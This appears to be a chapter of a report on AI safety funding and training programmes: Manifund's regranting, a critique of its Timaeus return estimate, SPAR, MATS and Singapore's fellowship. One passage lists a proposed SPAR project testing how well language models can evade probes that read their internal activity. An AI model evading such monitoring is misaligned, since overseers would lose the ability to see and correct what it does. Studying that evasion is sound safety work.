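Other people can add money to a project, as on Kickstarter. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review he wrote as a Manifund employee in 2025, Richardson gives the example of Gavin Leech, who wanted to write an overview of current AI safety research. Leech asked for $8,000 for a basic version or $17,000 for a fuller one. Two regrantors, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd, gave him $9,000. Other donors on the site added $12,000, and Open Philanthropy gave $5,000 after one of its staff read about the project in a forum post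 by Manifund. Leech published the overview in December 2024. He did not produce the glossy report for policymakers planned for the fuller version, because Open Philanthropy declined to fund it, and he put the surplus towards the next year's edition.

Large donors can pay into the whole programme, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate their own regrantor. Manifund asks them for an extra 5% on top of their donation towards its operating costs. In return, it handles the payments and works with them to understand what they want to achieve. Manifund advertises this service as a part-time programme officer for people who give at least $50,000 a year but don't know the field well.

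### Where $5.1 million went

On 6 July 2026, Manifund's dashboard *Where regrantors give* listed 331 grants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. The mean grant was about $15,400, less than half the LTFF's average in 2023–24. However, several regrantors often funded the same project, so the mean per project was higher, at about $25,400.

Manifund listed 146 of those grants under its 2025 round, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and used $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. The median grant was about $6,500. The eight best-funded projects, all organisations, teams or programmes, received $1.1 million, more than half the total. Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of very powerful AI, received the most, with $365,000 from five regrantors. A fellowship for people who blog about AI received $70,000, and other fellowships have also raised money on the site.

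Grants for one person's time were smaller. Joel Becker, then a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, granted $32,000 for one person's three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, granted two instalments of $10,000 for three months' work on Inspect, a program for testing AI models. Kidd, who runs MATS, gave $900 so that a student could present his work at a conference, a grant so small that few other funders would have processed it.

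### Joseph Bloom and Rob Long

Manifund often illustrates the programme with people who were working alone when a regrantor found them. Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when he received $25,000 in July 2023, enough for another six. That is $50,000 a year, half of what the LTFF manager later called a typical stipend. Bloom worked on mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. He used the time to release SAE Lens, a software library for this research, and worked with Google DeepMind on a related project. According to Manifund, the tools he built with Neuronpedia, another small grantee, are now widely used, and he leads work on model transparency at UK AISI.

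In October 2023, Becker paid Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, $7,200 ($1,440 a week) for five weeks he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Long had ideas for experiments and good contacts at the AI companies. He wanted little more than a desk and access to models, but was not sure he should ask for even that, which Becker found "preposterous". Long's organisation, Eleos AI, later assessed the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Manifund describes this as the first officially commissioned evaluation of its kind.

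Long's case is the better argument for regranting, because a fund that waits for applications cannot help someone who is too unsure to apply. Bloom was already looking for money and might have got it from the LTFF, though probably after a longer wait. Neither case shows how much difference the grant made, because both men had a record that an expert could recognise, and people like that often do well anyway.

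### Did the Timaeus grant grow 53-fold?

Manifund claims much more for the $143,200 that four regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues in August 2023. The money was their first research funding. They wanted to spend six months finding out whether it was worth pursuing developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, especially when the network changes abruptly. They founded an organisation called Timaeus that autumn and received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus two grants in 2025, of about $2 million and $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of its grants, includes one to Timaeus of $1,557,000 for operating expenses.

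In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient Giving had awarded $160 million. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats this as if Timaeus had been a start-up and the regrantors had owned shares in it. The sum goes as follows:

- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
- Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, which is $32 million.
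- $32 million divided by $599,700 is about 53.
- The regrantors' $143,200, multiplied by 53, comes to about $7.6 million.

Manifund adds that this one grant would more than repay the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting up to then. The regrantors received nothing, since nobody can own shares in a charity, and Manifund presents the estimate as an illustration. But it also uses the estimate to raise money, and the result depends heavily on several of the assumptions.

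According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the $160 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much compute Resolution needs. With only the base grant, the same method gives a 36-fold return and $5.16 million, slightly less than the programme had cost.

Manifund also treats each year's donations as one funding round and assumes that every round sold the same share of the organisation. It does not allow for each later round reducing the share owned by the 2023 investors. If every round sold a fifth of the organisation, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would leave those investors with 51% of their original stake, and the return would be 27-fold.

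| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's: 20% of $160 million | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| 20% of the $108 million base | 36 times | $5.2 million |
| 20% of $160 million, with each round selling a fifth | 27 times | $3.9 million |
| 50% of $160 million | 133 times | $19.1 million |
| 5% of $160 million | 13 times | $1.9 million |

The share credited to Timaeus matters most, and it is a guess. Manifund found that roughly half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and half from UK AISI, then chose 20% to be conservative, because Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI might deserve much of the credit. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* supports that caution, describing the grant as support for a new organisation led by Irving in a passage that does not mention Timaeus. Crediting the merger properly would require knowing how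 much Coefficient Giving would have given Irving if Timaeus had never existed. If it would have given him $150 million, Timaeus added $10 million, regardless of how many of its people now work at Resolution.

Even a correct share would measure funding, not research results, and Resolution has yet to spend most of the money. A large grant does show that a well-informed funder expects good work, but AI safety funding had also grown enormously since 2023. Coefficient Giving had made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026 alone, so a team of unchanged quality could have raised far more that year than in 2023. The later funders also did not judge independently of the first one. Hoogland told Richardson he was "pretty sure" that the public regrant had played a significant role in winning later grants.

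Timaeus and its collaborators published many papers, and Richardson thought they had shown that abrupt changes during training matter and that the approach was worth pursuing. However, he called his own understanding of the research shallow, and he worked for Manifund. He also thought the team would probably have found other money. The regrantors therefore most plausibly let the research begin several months earlier, as Hoogland himself said. That may well have been worth $143,200, but it is a much smaller achievement than causing a quarter of everything later credited to Timaeus, which is what the $7.6 million represents.

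Manifund picked this grant in 2026 because it had turned out best. Manifund argues that a few successes can show that the whole programme was worthwhile, since most of the benefit from this kind of giving comes from rare hits. That is reasonable if the value of the hits is known, but here it could be anywhere from $2 million to $19 million, depending on one guess. The best cases also don't show what the other 200 projects did with their money. Manifund compiled its list of successes by asking Claude to rank past grants and using six of its choices. Every grant is public, so an outsider could go through all of them, as Sempere did for the early LTFF grants, and count the disappointments too.

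### Experts who know the applicants

Evan Hubinger, the main funder of Timaeus, had already mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew things about Hoogland that a stranger could not learn from an application. Richardson calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, because a donor can know that Hubinger is an expert without knowing whom he would fund.

Manifund similarly argues that each professional grantmaker knows a limited number of people and subjects, and that the last $100,000 they give away in a year goes to weaker projects than the first. Someone outside a foundation who has noticed two or three good opportunities can therefore often find better uses for $100,000 than a grantmaker who has already funded their best options. Manifund also argues that giving budgets to more people is easier than hiring and training more grantmakers, that it can increase the budgets of those who choose well,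 and that one person can take a risk that a committee would avoid.

A commenter on the 2023 launch, who had been involved with the LTFF and had watched the Future Fund's programme, liked the LTFF's practice of averaging votes and thought he made better grants in a team than alone. Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen agreed that voting made sense for large grants, perhaps above $100,000, but thought that speed mattered more below about $20,000. Speed does seem more important for a researcher who needs three months' rent, since a delay can end the project and a bad grant wastes little money.

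The obvious objection is that regrantors will favour their friends. Commenters raised it at once because one of the first fourteen regrantors was Rachel Weinberg, Chen's wife, who was building the website and had a budget of $50,000. An anonymous commenter pointed out that she was young and had no record as a grantmaker, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Weinberg replied that she had also been uncomfortable and had at first refused, but that making grants herself had helped her find and fix many faults in the site. Chen said he had told the main donor in advance. Other commenters thought $10,000, or even play money, would have been enough for testing. Chen replied that $10,000 was about the size of a single grant. Weinberg later put some of her budget into Timaeus.

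Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used $250,000 of his budget for a new publication by his own centre. Richardson did not think the money was wasted, but said that a donor who wanted to support the centre could have given to it directly. Hendrycks objected to the grant being listed among the poor fits, since the publication was only two weeks old. Manifund does not forbid such grants, and Richardson suggested only that they deserved extra scepticism.

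Favouritism is hard to prevent here because it depends on the same personal knowledge that makes the method work. Hubinger's months with Hoogland could have given him an accurate opinion, a generous one, or both. Manifund relies mainly on publicity, since anyone can read the regrantor's reasons and see how the grants turn out. Richardson counts support from several regrantors as further evidence that a project is good, but it guards against favouritism only if they assess the project separately. Manifund reports that Weinberg and Kidd added money to Timaeus because of Hubinger's endorsement, so the four names listed did not represent four separate assessments.

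People whom no regrantor knows have a harder time getting funded. Commenters noticed in 2023 that the regrantors were mostly Americans, many of them from the San Francisco Bay Area, and one feared that good projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America would be overlooked. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had basically no effect on what he funded. Weinberg accepted the criticism and said many people were already unhappy about how much harder it was to get money without Bay Area connections. Manifund asked for introductions to candidates from elsewhere.

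### Rejection in public

Manifund's public project pages protect donors but expose applicants. Even if nobody funds a project, its page shows who asked for money, how much and why, and a future employer can read it. The LTFF, by contrast, let grantees stay out of its public reports. A commenter on the 2023 launch thought Manifund should eventually keep some details private, such as one applicant's medical expenses. Another pointed out that someone with a rare name is much easier to find through a search engine than someone called John Smith, and that this alone could discourage good people from applying.

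Chen replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private. He gave a 30% chance that Manifund would change course within a year. The launch post advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere, for example to the LTFF. This was useful advice in 2023, but it depended on the LTFF staying open.

Publicity has helped successful applicants, as Hoogland's and Leech's later funding suggests. Early-career researchers have to weigh that possible benefit against the risk that anyone could find their request if it goes unfunded. They may not get an explanation either, because regrantors can ignore requests that don't interest them. LTFF applicants could expect a decision, even if it came late.

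### Who spends the budgets

Manifund would like regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the work, including finding projects, writing up grants and keeping in touch with recipients. It hopes they will also provide feedback and mentoring, which it says LTFF managers are often too busy to provide. Some regrantors surely do, but five hours a month for all of this leaves very little time to supervise anyone's research.

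Regrantors also differ greatly in how active they are. Manifund's dashboard lists 146 grants in the 2025 round, of which Kidd made 38 and Chen made 30, almost half between them. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for that round, Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu, do not appear in the list. They may have given up their budgets or never taken them. An applicant who wrote to one of them because of the announcement would not have received a grant from them.

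Chen noticed that the regrants he thought fitted the programme least well often came from extremely busy people, who gave $100,000 or more to an organisation that was already well funded. Such a grant takes less work than finding ten unknown researchers. Yet he was reluctant to drop busy regrantors, because competence and good connections are usually what make them busy, and famous names help Manifund raise money. He also recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which every regrantor thought the project was obviously good and hoped somebody else would pay.

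One reader of Manifund's post on Timaeus proposed that projects repay small early funders out of later, larger grants. For example, a project that received $50,000 from a small funder and later $500,000 from a large one would return $50,000 to the small funder. Small funders could then support promising people early without using up their budgets. This would reward regrantors for acting quickly, but also for predicting what the largest funder will like, whereas a researcher with an unfashionable idea needs someone willing to disagree with that funder.

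### The 2026 round and regrantors with their own money

For 2026, Manifund sought at least $2 million and hoped for $5 million. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each and keep the rest for those who did well. With $5 million, it would give starting budgets of $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to another 20.

Manifund later named 34 people to whom it would like to give budgets of $50,000 each, or $1.7 million in total. On 7 September 2026 the offer in the post still began with ["if we raise $2m"], which suggests that not all the money had arrived, although organisations don't always update old posts. Many of the 34 had said they were willing, but Manifund stressed that this was not a list of people who had agreed, and it announced no budgets in the post. Most were former regrantors, AI company employees, founders or other well-known people in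 the field. The category for people with unusual networks had only one name, a college student on leave, and Manifund admitted that it needed more. It had also tried to avoid people who already had good ways to recommend grants, such as the evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a newer funding system that imports applications from Manifund.

Manifund's other plan for 2026 was to find regrantors who could fund their own grants. Many of its best regrantors had worked at AI companies and knew the research, but could not easily sell their shares. Some were now able to sell, so Manifund asked them to pay for part of their own budgets. Anyone with at least $50,000 to donate could also join as a fully self-funded regrantor and choose the recipients, while Manifund handled the contracts and transfers.

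Manifund encourages self-funded regrantors to lend to companies or invest in them, as well as make ordinary grants, and returns any proceeds to the regrantor's account for the next project. Regrantors can also agree in advance to buy a particular piece of work. One offered $10,000 for three long essays. An independent researcher might find such an agreement easier to get than a grant for six months of open-ended study, but would need other money to live on until the work was finished.

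This arrangement removes the outside donor, one of the few people who might question a regrantor's choices. It also makes researchers who are supposed to be independent of AI companies rely more on money from those companies' employees. Seven of the 34 people on Manifund's list worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They would be giving as individuals, and several had a long record of supporting outside research, but someone planning to criticise either company might hesitate to ask them for money.

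## SPAR: part-time research under a mentor

Twice a year, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) matches people who want to try AI safety research with more experienced researchers, who mentor them through three months of part-time work online. Manifund regrantors can cover a newcomer's living costs, which SPAR does not, but they seldom have time to supervise the work.

### From university groups to Kairos

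Groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran SPAR's early rounds for students. They took projects in two waves, one for universities on semesters and one for those on quarters. In *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*, Sett counted 18 projects in one wave, most of them in alignment.

SPAR was in its fifth iteration when Kairos took it over. Kairos is a nonprofit, founded in 2024, that trains people for careers in AI safety. It ran its first round of SPAR in spring 2025, and the programme has grown very quickly since then.

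| Round | Projects | Mentees | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early autumn wave | 18 | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | more than 40 | – | – |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 80 | 309 | – |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | more than 400 | 2,400 |
| Autumn 2026 | – | well over 500 expected | 6,000 |

The autumn 2025 mentees lived in 55 countries, according to Kairos. For spring 2026, SPAR announced more than 130 projects, about 50% more than in the previous round. It said it had not lowered its standard for mentors. It also accepted biosecurity projects for the first time.

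Applications then rose much faster than places. Kairos (2026) reported that many of the 6,000 autumn applications seemed weaker than before, though the number of strong ones had also risen. If SPAR accepts 550 people, about 9% of applicants will get in, compared with about 17% in the spring.

Until 2026 Kairos kept the cost of each extra participant low, and in January of that year it had only three employees for all its programmes. It has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years, and it had 12 employees when it announced the funding. Kairos credits Asya Bergal, the former LTFF chair, and her colleagues at Coefficient Giving with substantially shaping its new strategy. SPAR participants therefore depend indirectly on Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, even if they joined because they disagree with it.

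### Three months as a mentee

From 17 December, applicants for the spring 2026 round could browse SPAR's list of projects. Rohan Gupta, an independent researcher, proposed testing how well language models can evade probes, which are simple tools for reading a model's internal activity. Another mentor proposed studying how much an outsider can learn about a model from the radio signals and power use of the chips it runs on. Other projects covered legal personhood for AI and spotting engineered viruses in genetic data.

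Applicants had until 14 January to answer general questions and a further set for each project. Most mentors read applications as they arrived, so applying early helped. The choice of project mattered a lot, because one project in the previous round had received 249 applications and another only five. SPAR's *Advice for applying* suggests applying to many projects that need a skill the applicant already has.

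In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Extra applications probably help less than these figures suggest. The 13% rate implies roughly a 9% chance per application. Someone who sent eight applications, each with that same independent chance, would get a place just over half the time, but the actual rate was a third. One likely reason is that all eight mentors read much the same CV, so whatever puts off one may put off the others. People who apply to only one project may also pick one that suits them unusually well.

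Mentors decide whom to accept, without needing SPAR's approval, and can take several people or nobody. Decisions came out in the first week of February and work began on 16 February.

Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, depending on the project, or 65 to 260 hours over the thirteen weeks to 16 May. Sixty-five hours is less than two weeks of full-time work. Mentees can find out in that time whether they enjoy research, but they can rarely finish a piece of it.

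Mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week on supervision. Since SPAR had about three mentees per mentor, that averages 40 minutes to a little over three hours a week for each mentee, some of it in group meetings. In 2025 SPAR expected each team to meet weekly and to see its mentor every week or two. Even 40 minutes a week is far more guidance than an LTFF grantee could expect from the fund.

Teams must also write midterm and final reports, according to SPAR's 2025 listing *Mentor*. A midterm report can reveal a failing project in time to change it, provided that somebody reads it and acts. Kairos had too few employees to follow up on many of them closely. For 2026, it planned to hire research managers, who keep projects on course without setting their scientific direction. Its job advertisement *SPAR Research Manager* describes regular check-ins with mentors, short individual conversations with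 mentees, and follow-up when midterm feedback reveals a problem.

The round ends with Demo Day, an online conference where teams present their work to possible employers and collaborators. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) advertised more than 90 projects, with an hour for short talks and 90 minutes for posters, less than a minute per poster for a visitor who wanted to see them all. The career fair was probably more useful to most mentees. It included METR, MATS and Coefficient Giving, and its first half hour was for SPAR participants only. One year's prizes totaled $7,000, so few participants can count on them for income.

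Many teams continue after the three months. Diogo Cruz, an independent researcher, and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, of the university MBZUAI, worked with earlier mentees on a test of how well AI agents understand their own situation. In spring 2026 they offered new mentees a project to develop the test further.

### Pay and compute

In 2025, SPAR called itself a volunteer programme and told its spring mentees that it did not pay them but was exploring ways to do so. A year later, it still had no general stipend for mentees or mentors. Kairos' 2026 job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, lists stipends for one or both groups among the changes under consideration. When Kairos announced its $50 million, it said it would hire more staff for SPAR and worry less about the cost of compute, but it did not promise stipends.

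SPAR does pay for research expenses. It says each project can apply for up to $30,000 for compute, access to commercial AI models and similar costs. That maximum is ten times what Le budgeted for six months of compute, although a whole team shares it.

Paying the mentees would be expensive but possible. MATS pays its full-time fellows a stipend equal to about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. At that rate, a SPAR mentee who worked 20 hours a week would earn about $8,100 over the round. Paying 500 mentees that amount would cost about $4 million a round, or $16 million over two years, nearly a third of what Kairos has raised for all its programmes. The actual cost would be lower because many mentees work fewer hours.

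### Is feedback worth more than money to a beginner?

The argument for an unpaid place is that a beginner working alone lacks feedback more than money. The newcomer with the two-month LTFF grant had nobody to help choose and judge the work, and a bigger grant would not have changed that. A mentor who has abandoned a few projects of their own can often help with both in an hour.

Former mentees describe similar benefits. Noah, who studied the economic risks of advanced AI, told SPAR that his mentor was "involved in the trenches with us from the beginning", made time for individual conversations and shared his contacts. Harry, who worked on training AI agents that people can shut down, called SPAR the "foot in the door" that people need when they move into research. SPAR chose these comments to attract applicants, so they show what satisfied participants valued but not how often a mentor was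 too busy to help.

One objection is that feedback is worth more than money only to someone who already has enough money. SPAR has always been designed for people who already have an income or other support. Its 2025 guidance said that the small time commitment let people who worked or studied build their skills in their spare time. Students have grants, loans or parents to support them, and engineers have salaries. Someone who has just left a job to do research full-time has none of these, and would need $5,400 to cover three months at Le's very modest living costs. They could take a part-time job and still do 20 hours of research a week, but they would have little time left to apply to funders.

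The people who can most easily afford to work unpaid are not necessarily the best researchers. Even a perfectly fair selection by mentors would miss people who did not apply because the programme is unpaid.

A part-time online programme is much cheaper to join than one that requires a move. A programmer in Nairobi with a full-time job can do five hours a week without getting a visa, paying a deposit on a flat or losing income, so SPAR may be more accessible to them than a generous stipend in California. It is least suitable for people who need an income immediately. They would do better to find a grant first and then use SPAR for the supervision that a small grant does not provide.

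### Independent researchers as mentors

Independent researchers can also join SPAR as mentors to get help with their own projects. In its call for autumn 2025 mentors, SPAR listed them among the people it wanted and said they needed no previous mentoring experience. It normally expects mentors to have as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow. Other applicants must show very clear credentials, and SPAR accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional cases.

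A mentor proposes a three-month project and explains how it would reduce catastrophic risk. If SPAR accepts the proposal, it advertises the project and handles most of the administration. The mentor writes the application questions and chooses among the applicants, and is not obliged to go ahead until they accept someone.

If an independent researcher takes three mentees for 10 hours a week each and spends five hours a week supervising them, the project gains 30 hours of work for five hours of the researcher's time. It may also get a much larger compute budget than a small grant would cover. This is worthwhile if the work divides into parts that a beginner can do, such as running the same test on many models. But many mentees have never done research before, so there is a real risk that the mentor will have to redo everything, which would make the arrangement a poor use of time. Theoretical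 work is probably harder to divide than experiments.

A little-known mentor may also struggle to attract applicants, since SPAR notes that prominent mentors and organisations usually get the most. Lesser-known independent mentors are therefore a sensible choice for applicants who want a better chance of being accepted.

Mentors also have to apply early. For spring 2026, applications closed more than ten weeks before the research began, so a researcher on a six-month grant would have to apply by the start of the grant to have results in time for a renewal. Mentors earn no income from the work, and nobody supervises them. SPAR's staff look at the proposal and Kairos plans to help newer mentors manage their teams, but if an independent researcher's agenda is mistaken, three other people could easily end up working on it.

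### Papers, jobs and rejected applicants

SPAR says that most projects lead to papers or preprints with mentees among the authors, and that some have appeared at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It does not say how many papers there were or how many were preprints, which researchers can post without peer review.

Kairos reports that around 80 people from its programmes were working full-time at organisations it considered part of the core of AI safety. It had an AI agent search for everyone in its records who worked full-time in the field, and staff then checked each case by hand. The count covers all of Kairos's programmes, including its support for student groups, so the number for SPAR alone may be lower. Kairos had trained more than 1,000 people by then, so the share was about 8% or less. But it calls the estimate conservative, and many recent participants are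 still at university.

Kairos also believes that its most promising participants (for SPAR, roughly the top tenth of mentees) now begin useful work within about 5 to 9 months, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. Kairos thinks the main reason is that people feel more urgency and are more willing to drop out of university or leave a well-paid job. If so, much of the change came from events in AI and would have happened without SPAR.

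The job figure also counts every safety job as a benefit, but whether a job helps depends on what the person does in it. A commenter on Kairos's announcement imagined that AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine people who make their systems more capable. Capability jobs pay well and attract plenty of applicants, so safety researchers could be scarcer, and training more of them might help the companies move faster. Another commenter, who runs a university AI safety group, replied that Kairos looks for people who care about the outcome and gets them to consider whether to work at such companies. The first commenter was not satisfied and wanted a serious effort to persuade people to leave jobs where they make matters worse.

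It is even harder to know how many of the 80 would have found similar jobs anyway. Greta, another former mentee, received an offer from Google for an AI safety role during the programme and started as it ended. She thought SPAR had helped, and it may well have, but someone who gets such an offer within three months was probably already a strong candidate. Kairos surveys participants before and after its programmes, and points out that many of the 80 had no contact with any other AI safety programme. That makes it more plausible that Kairos deserves much of the credit, but it doesn't show what those people would have done if SPAR had rejected them.

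Some rejected applicants keep trying to contribute. Garg reports having applied for AI safety positions, mostly without success, and responded by publishing *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a survey of the projects that such programmes offer. Others may reapply, find a mentor at their own university or take a job directly.

SPAR could better estimate its effect on mentees' careers by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. It tells them that the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small, which would make them a good comparison group. If, for example, 8% of mentees later found safety jobs, and so did 6% of the applicants whom mentors had ranked just below them, SPAR would have added about 20 jobs per 1,000 mentees, rather than the 80 found by counting mentees alone. If only 1% of those applicants had found such jobs, it would have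 added 70.

Kairos may soon have better data on this. It is testing Talent Commons, a shared database where programmes can record participants and job applicants who agree to be included, and hopes to use it to track what training programmes achieve. To measure SPAR's effect, Kairos would need to follow the rejected applicants as carefully as the mentees, including those who leave the field and have little reason to update their profiles.

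## Full-time fellowships, from MATS to Singapore in 2026

A full-time fellowship provides both an income and a mentor, usually for three to five months, whereas SPAR doesn't cover its mentees' living costs and the LTFF left its grantees to find their own guidance. In return, fellows give up some choice over what they study and where they live. MATS is the largest of these programmes. In 2026 nonprofits in Cape Town and Singapore held their first fellowships, and OpenAI followed Anthropic in setting one up.

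### How MATS works

MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time and places them with around 100 mentors, many of whom work at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One or more mentors run a "stream", a group of related projects built around a single research agenda. Each stream belongs to a broader track, such as theory, biosecurity or policy. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, people apply first to tracks and then, if they are accepted to the next stage, to streams. Streams and applicants rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

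About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process. Language models screened out those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against set criteria. On the empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI systems, research skill made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS also adjusted the research mark for relevance, counting experience close to the chosen streams in full, adjacent experience at 85% and distant experience at 60%. An applicant from a distant field who earned 80 out of 100 for research would have that mark reduced to 48, losing 16 points from the overall score. The adjustment is reasonable for a programme that allows only twelve weeks for a project, but it works against people the usual routes overlook, whom MATS says it especially wants.

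About 600 applicants reached the mentors, and about 120, or 5.5% of everyone who applied, got offers. MATS may also contact an applicant's references. One applicant, yeedrag, who described the process in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), could name a manager from a summer internship and a professor who had supervised a published paper, but someone who has spent a year working alone on an LTFF grant may have nobody comparable to ask.

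Fellows work 40 hours a week and can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Joshua Engels, a Google DeepMind researcher, offers one to two hours, according to his MATS stream page. SPAR mentees may get about as much time with their mentors. The programs differ more in how long participants work, with 480 hours over twelve full weeks for fellows and 65 to 260 hours at SPAR.

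Research managers provide the rest of the supervision. They meet most fellows and mentors every week, help when a project gets stuck and track progress. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows usually scope their project with their mentor in the early weeks. They write a research plan partway through and present a poster at the end, so someone should notice if a project lacks a clear question well before the funding ends.

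For winter 2027, MATS pays $1,600 a week, up 28% from $1,250 in autumn 2026, or $19,200 for the full programme. It also covers housing, travel, office space, and weekday lunches and dinners, so fellows can save far more of their stipend than someone paying rent from a grant of the same size, though they may owe tax on the stipend. When it opened applications, MATS announced that fellows on technical projects can spend up to $16,000 a month on compute and other fellows up to $8,000.

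### From grant applications to a funded extension

MATS used to rely on outside funders to support fellows after the main programme. An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* told fellows who wanted an extension to raise the money for housing, living expenses and an office themselves, midway through the programme. This helps explain why more than two-thirds of each cohort applied to the LTFF. Fellows had to apply about six weeks into a project, when few would have had results. MATS held workshops on writing grant applications and expected funders to rely mostly on the mentor's opinion.

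MATS now arranges funding for extensions itself. An extension lasts 6 or 12 months and pays $7,680 a month, plus housing and compute. The stipend totals $92,160 over a year, slightly below the $100,000 that the LTFF manager considered typical in 2024, but the LTFF did not normally add housing. Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. About 80% of those who apply for an extension get one. When advertising the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS said that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, which is a stronger claim because not every fellow applies. If 70 out of 100 fellows applied and 80% of them succeeded, 56 would stay on.

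The new arrangement spares fellows a second round of applications at a bad time, but it also gives mentors more power. A MATS fellow who falls out with their mentor may lose both their supervision and the next year's income, whereas an LTFF grantee who disagreed with an adviser could stop taking the advice and keep the grant.

The extension gives fellows time to finish their work. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who stayed for four months. When MATS checked about five months later, 75% had published results as a paper, a forum post or code. Conferences had accepted 57% of those, or about 43% of the whole group if the shares apply to all 36. The conference figure is more informative because anyone can publish a forum post.

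### What MATS alumni report

MATS says it has 631 alumni and that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. It also says that 10% of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active.

An earlier survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, counted independent researchers separately from people with jobs. Of respondents, 49% were working or interning in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Many of the independent researchers presumably needed grants. Only 1.4% said they worked on making AI systems more capable.

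*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a critical review, gives the alumni survey's response rate as 46%. If 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. The true share was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it.

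The review also objects to how MATS measured its own contribution. MATS reported that 78% of respondents with a publication said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Someone who thought there was a small chance of this could honestly answer "possibly", so the combined figure is very weak evidence that the programme made the difference. MATS also had no comparison group. Chris Clay, who compiled more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, had publicly asked someone to estimate how many of them would have entered the field anyway. The review's author knew of nobody who had tried.

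Like SPAR, MATS could use narrowly rejected applicants as a comparison group, and it has numerical scores to help identify them.

A second survey, in 2025, asked alumni how MATS had helped them and received 123 replies. Alumni mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional contacts 24 times and a reference from their mentor 21 times. The MATS analysis concludes that contacts and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true only if the last three answers are added together. Its employment figures are less credible. In the most recent group, 94% supposedly worked for an AI safety organisation and 100% for a leading AI company, but the summary on the same page puts the share at safety organisations at roughly 50% to 80%. The analysis warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and it treats the results as an upper bound on what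 MATS achieved.

### The first Singapore AI Safety Fellowship

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) is an office and community for people in the field. Before it had a fellowship, organisers planned a four-week training camp there for June 2025. They asked for $15,304 on Manifund to train 12 people, or about $1,275 each. Singapore's government-backed AI Safety Institute already paid the project director's salary, and the technical director volunteered. The minimum budget had no stipends, and the organisers listed participants dropping out for lack of money as one of the main risks.

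SASH scheduled its first fellowship, which provides both funding and supervision, for 21 September to 4 December 2026. Fellows receive S$5,000 a month, or about US$3,900 at an exchange rate of 0.78. SASH also pays for their housing and their travel to and from Singapore, and offers up to US$30,000 of compute for each project that needs it. The training camp's minimum budget equals about four months of one fellow's stipend.

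Each fellow meets weekly with an experienced researcher, who advises on the project, and a research manager, who also helps with career plans. Fellows work from SASH's office in Chinatown. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, advises the programme, according to HeySuccess's listing *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*. The two programmes have much in common, including how they divide work between mentors and research managers.

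The choice of mentors is more unusual. SASH confirmed mentors from Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China and from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety and governance. It also confirmed mentors from Oxford, the National University of Singapore and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit based in California. SASH wants researchers from China and the West to know and trust each other well enough to keep working together. A fellowship in Berkeley is less able to help with this if Chinese researchers struggle to get American visas. Eleven weeks is a short time to build such relationships, though sharing an office and a project probably helps more than meeting at a conference.

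Fellows do joint research on technical safety or governance, and may finish with a paper, a policy brief or a blog post. SASH asks for a record of strong technical research, whereas MATS does not require experience in AI safety, so the Singapore programme seems better suited to a researcher who has already had a grant than to a beginner.

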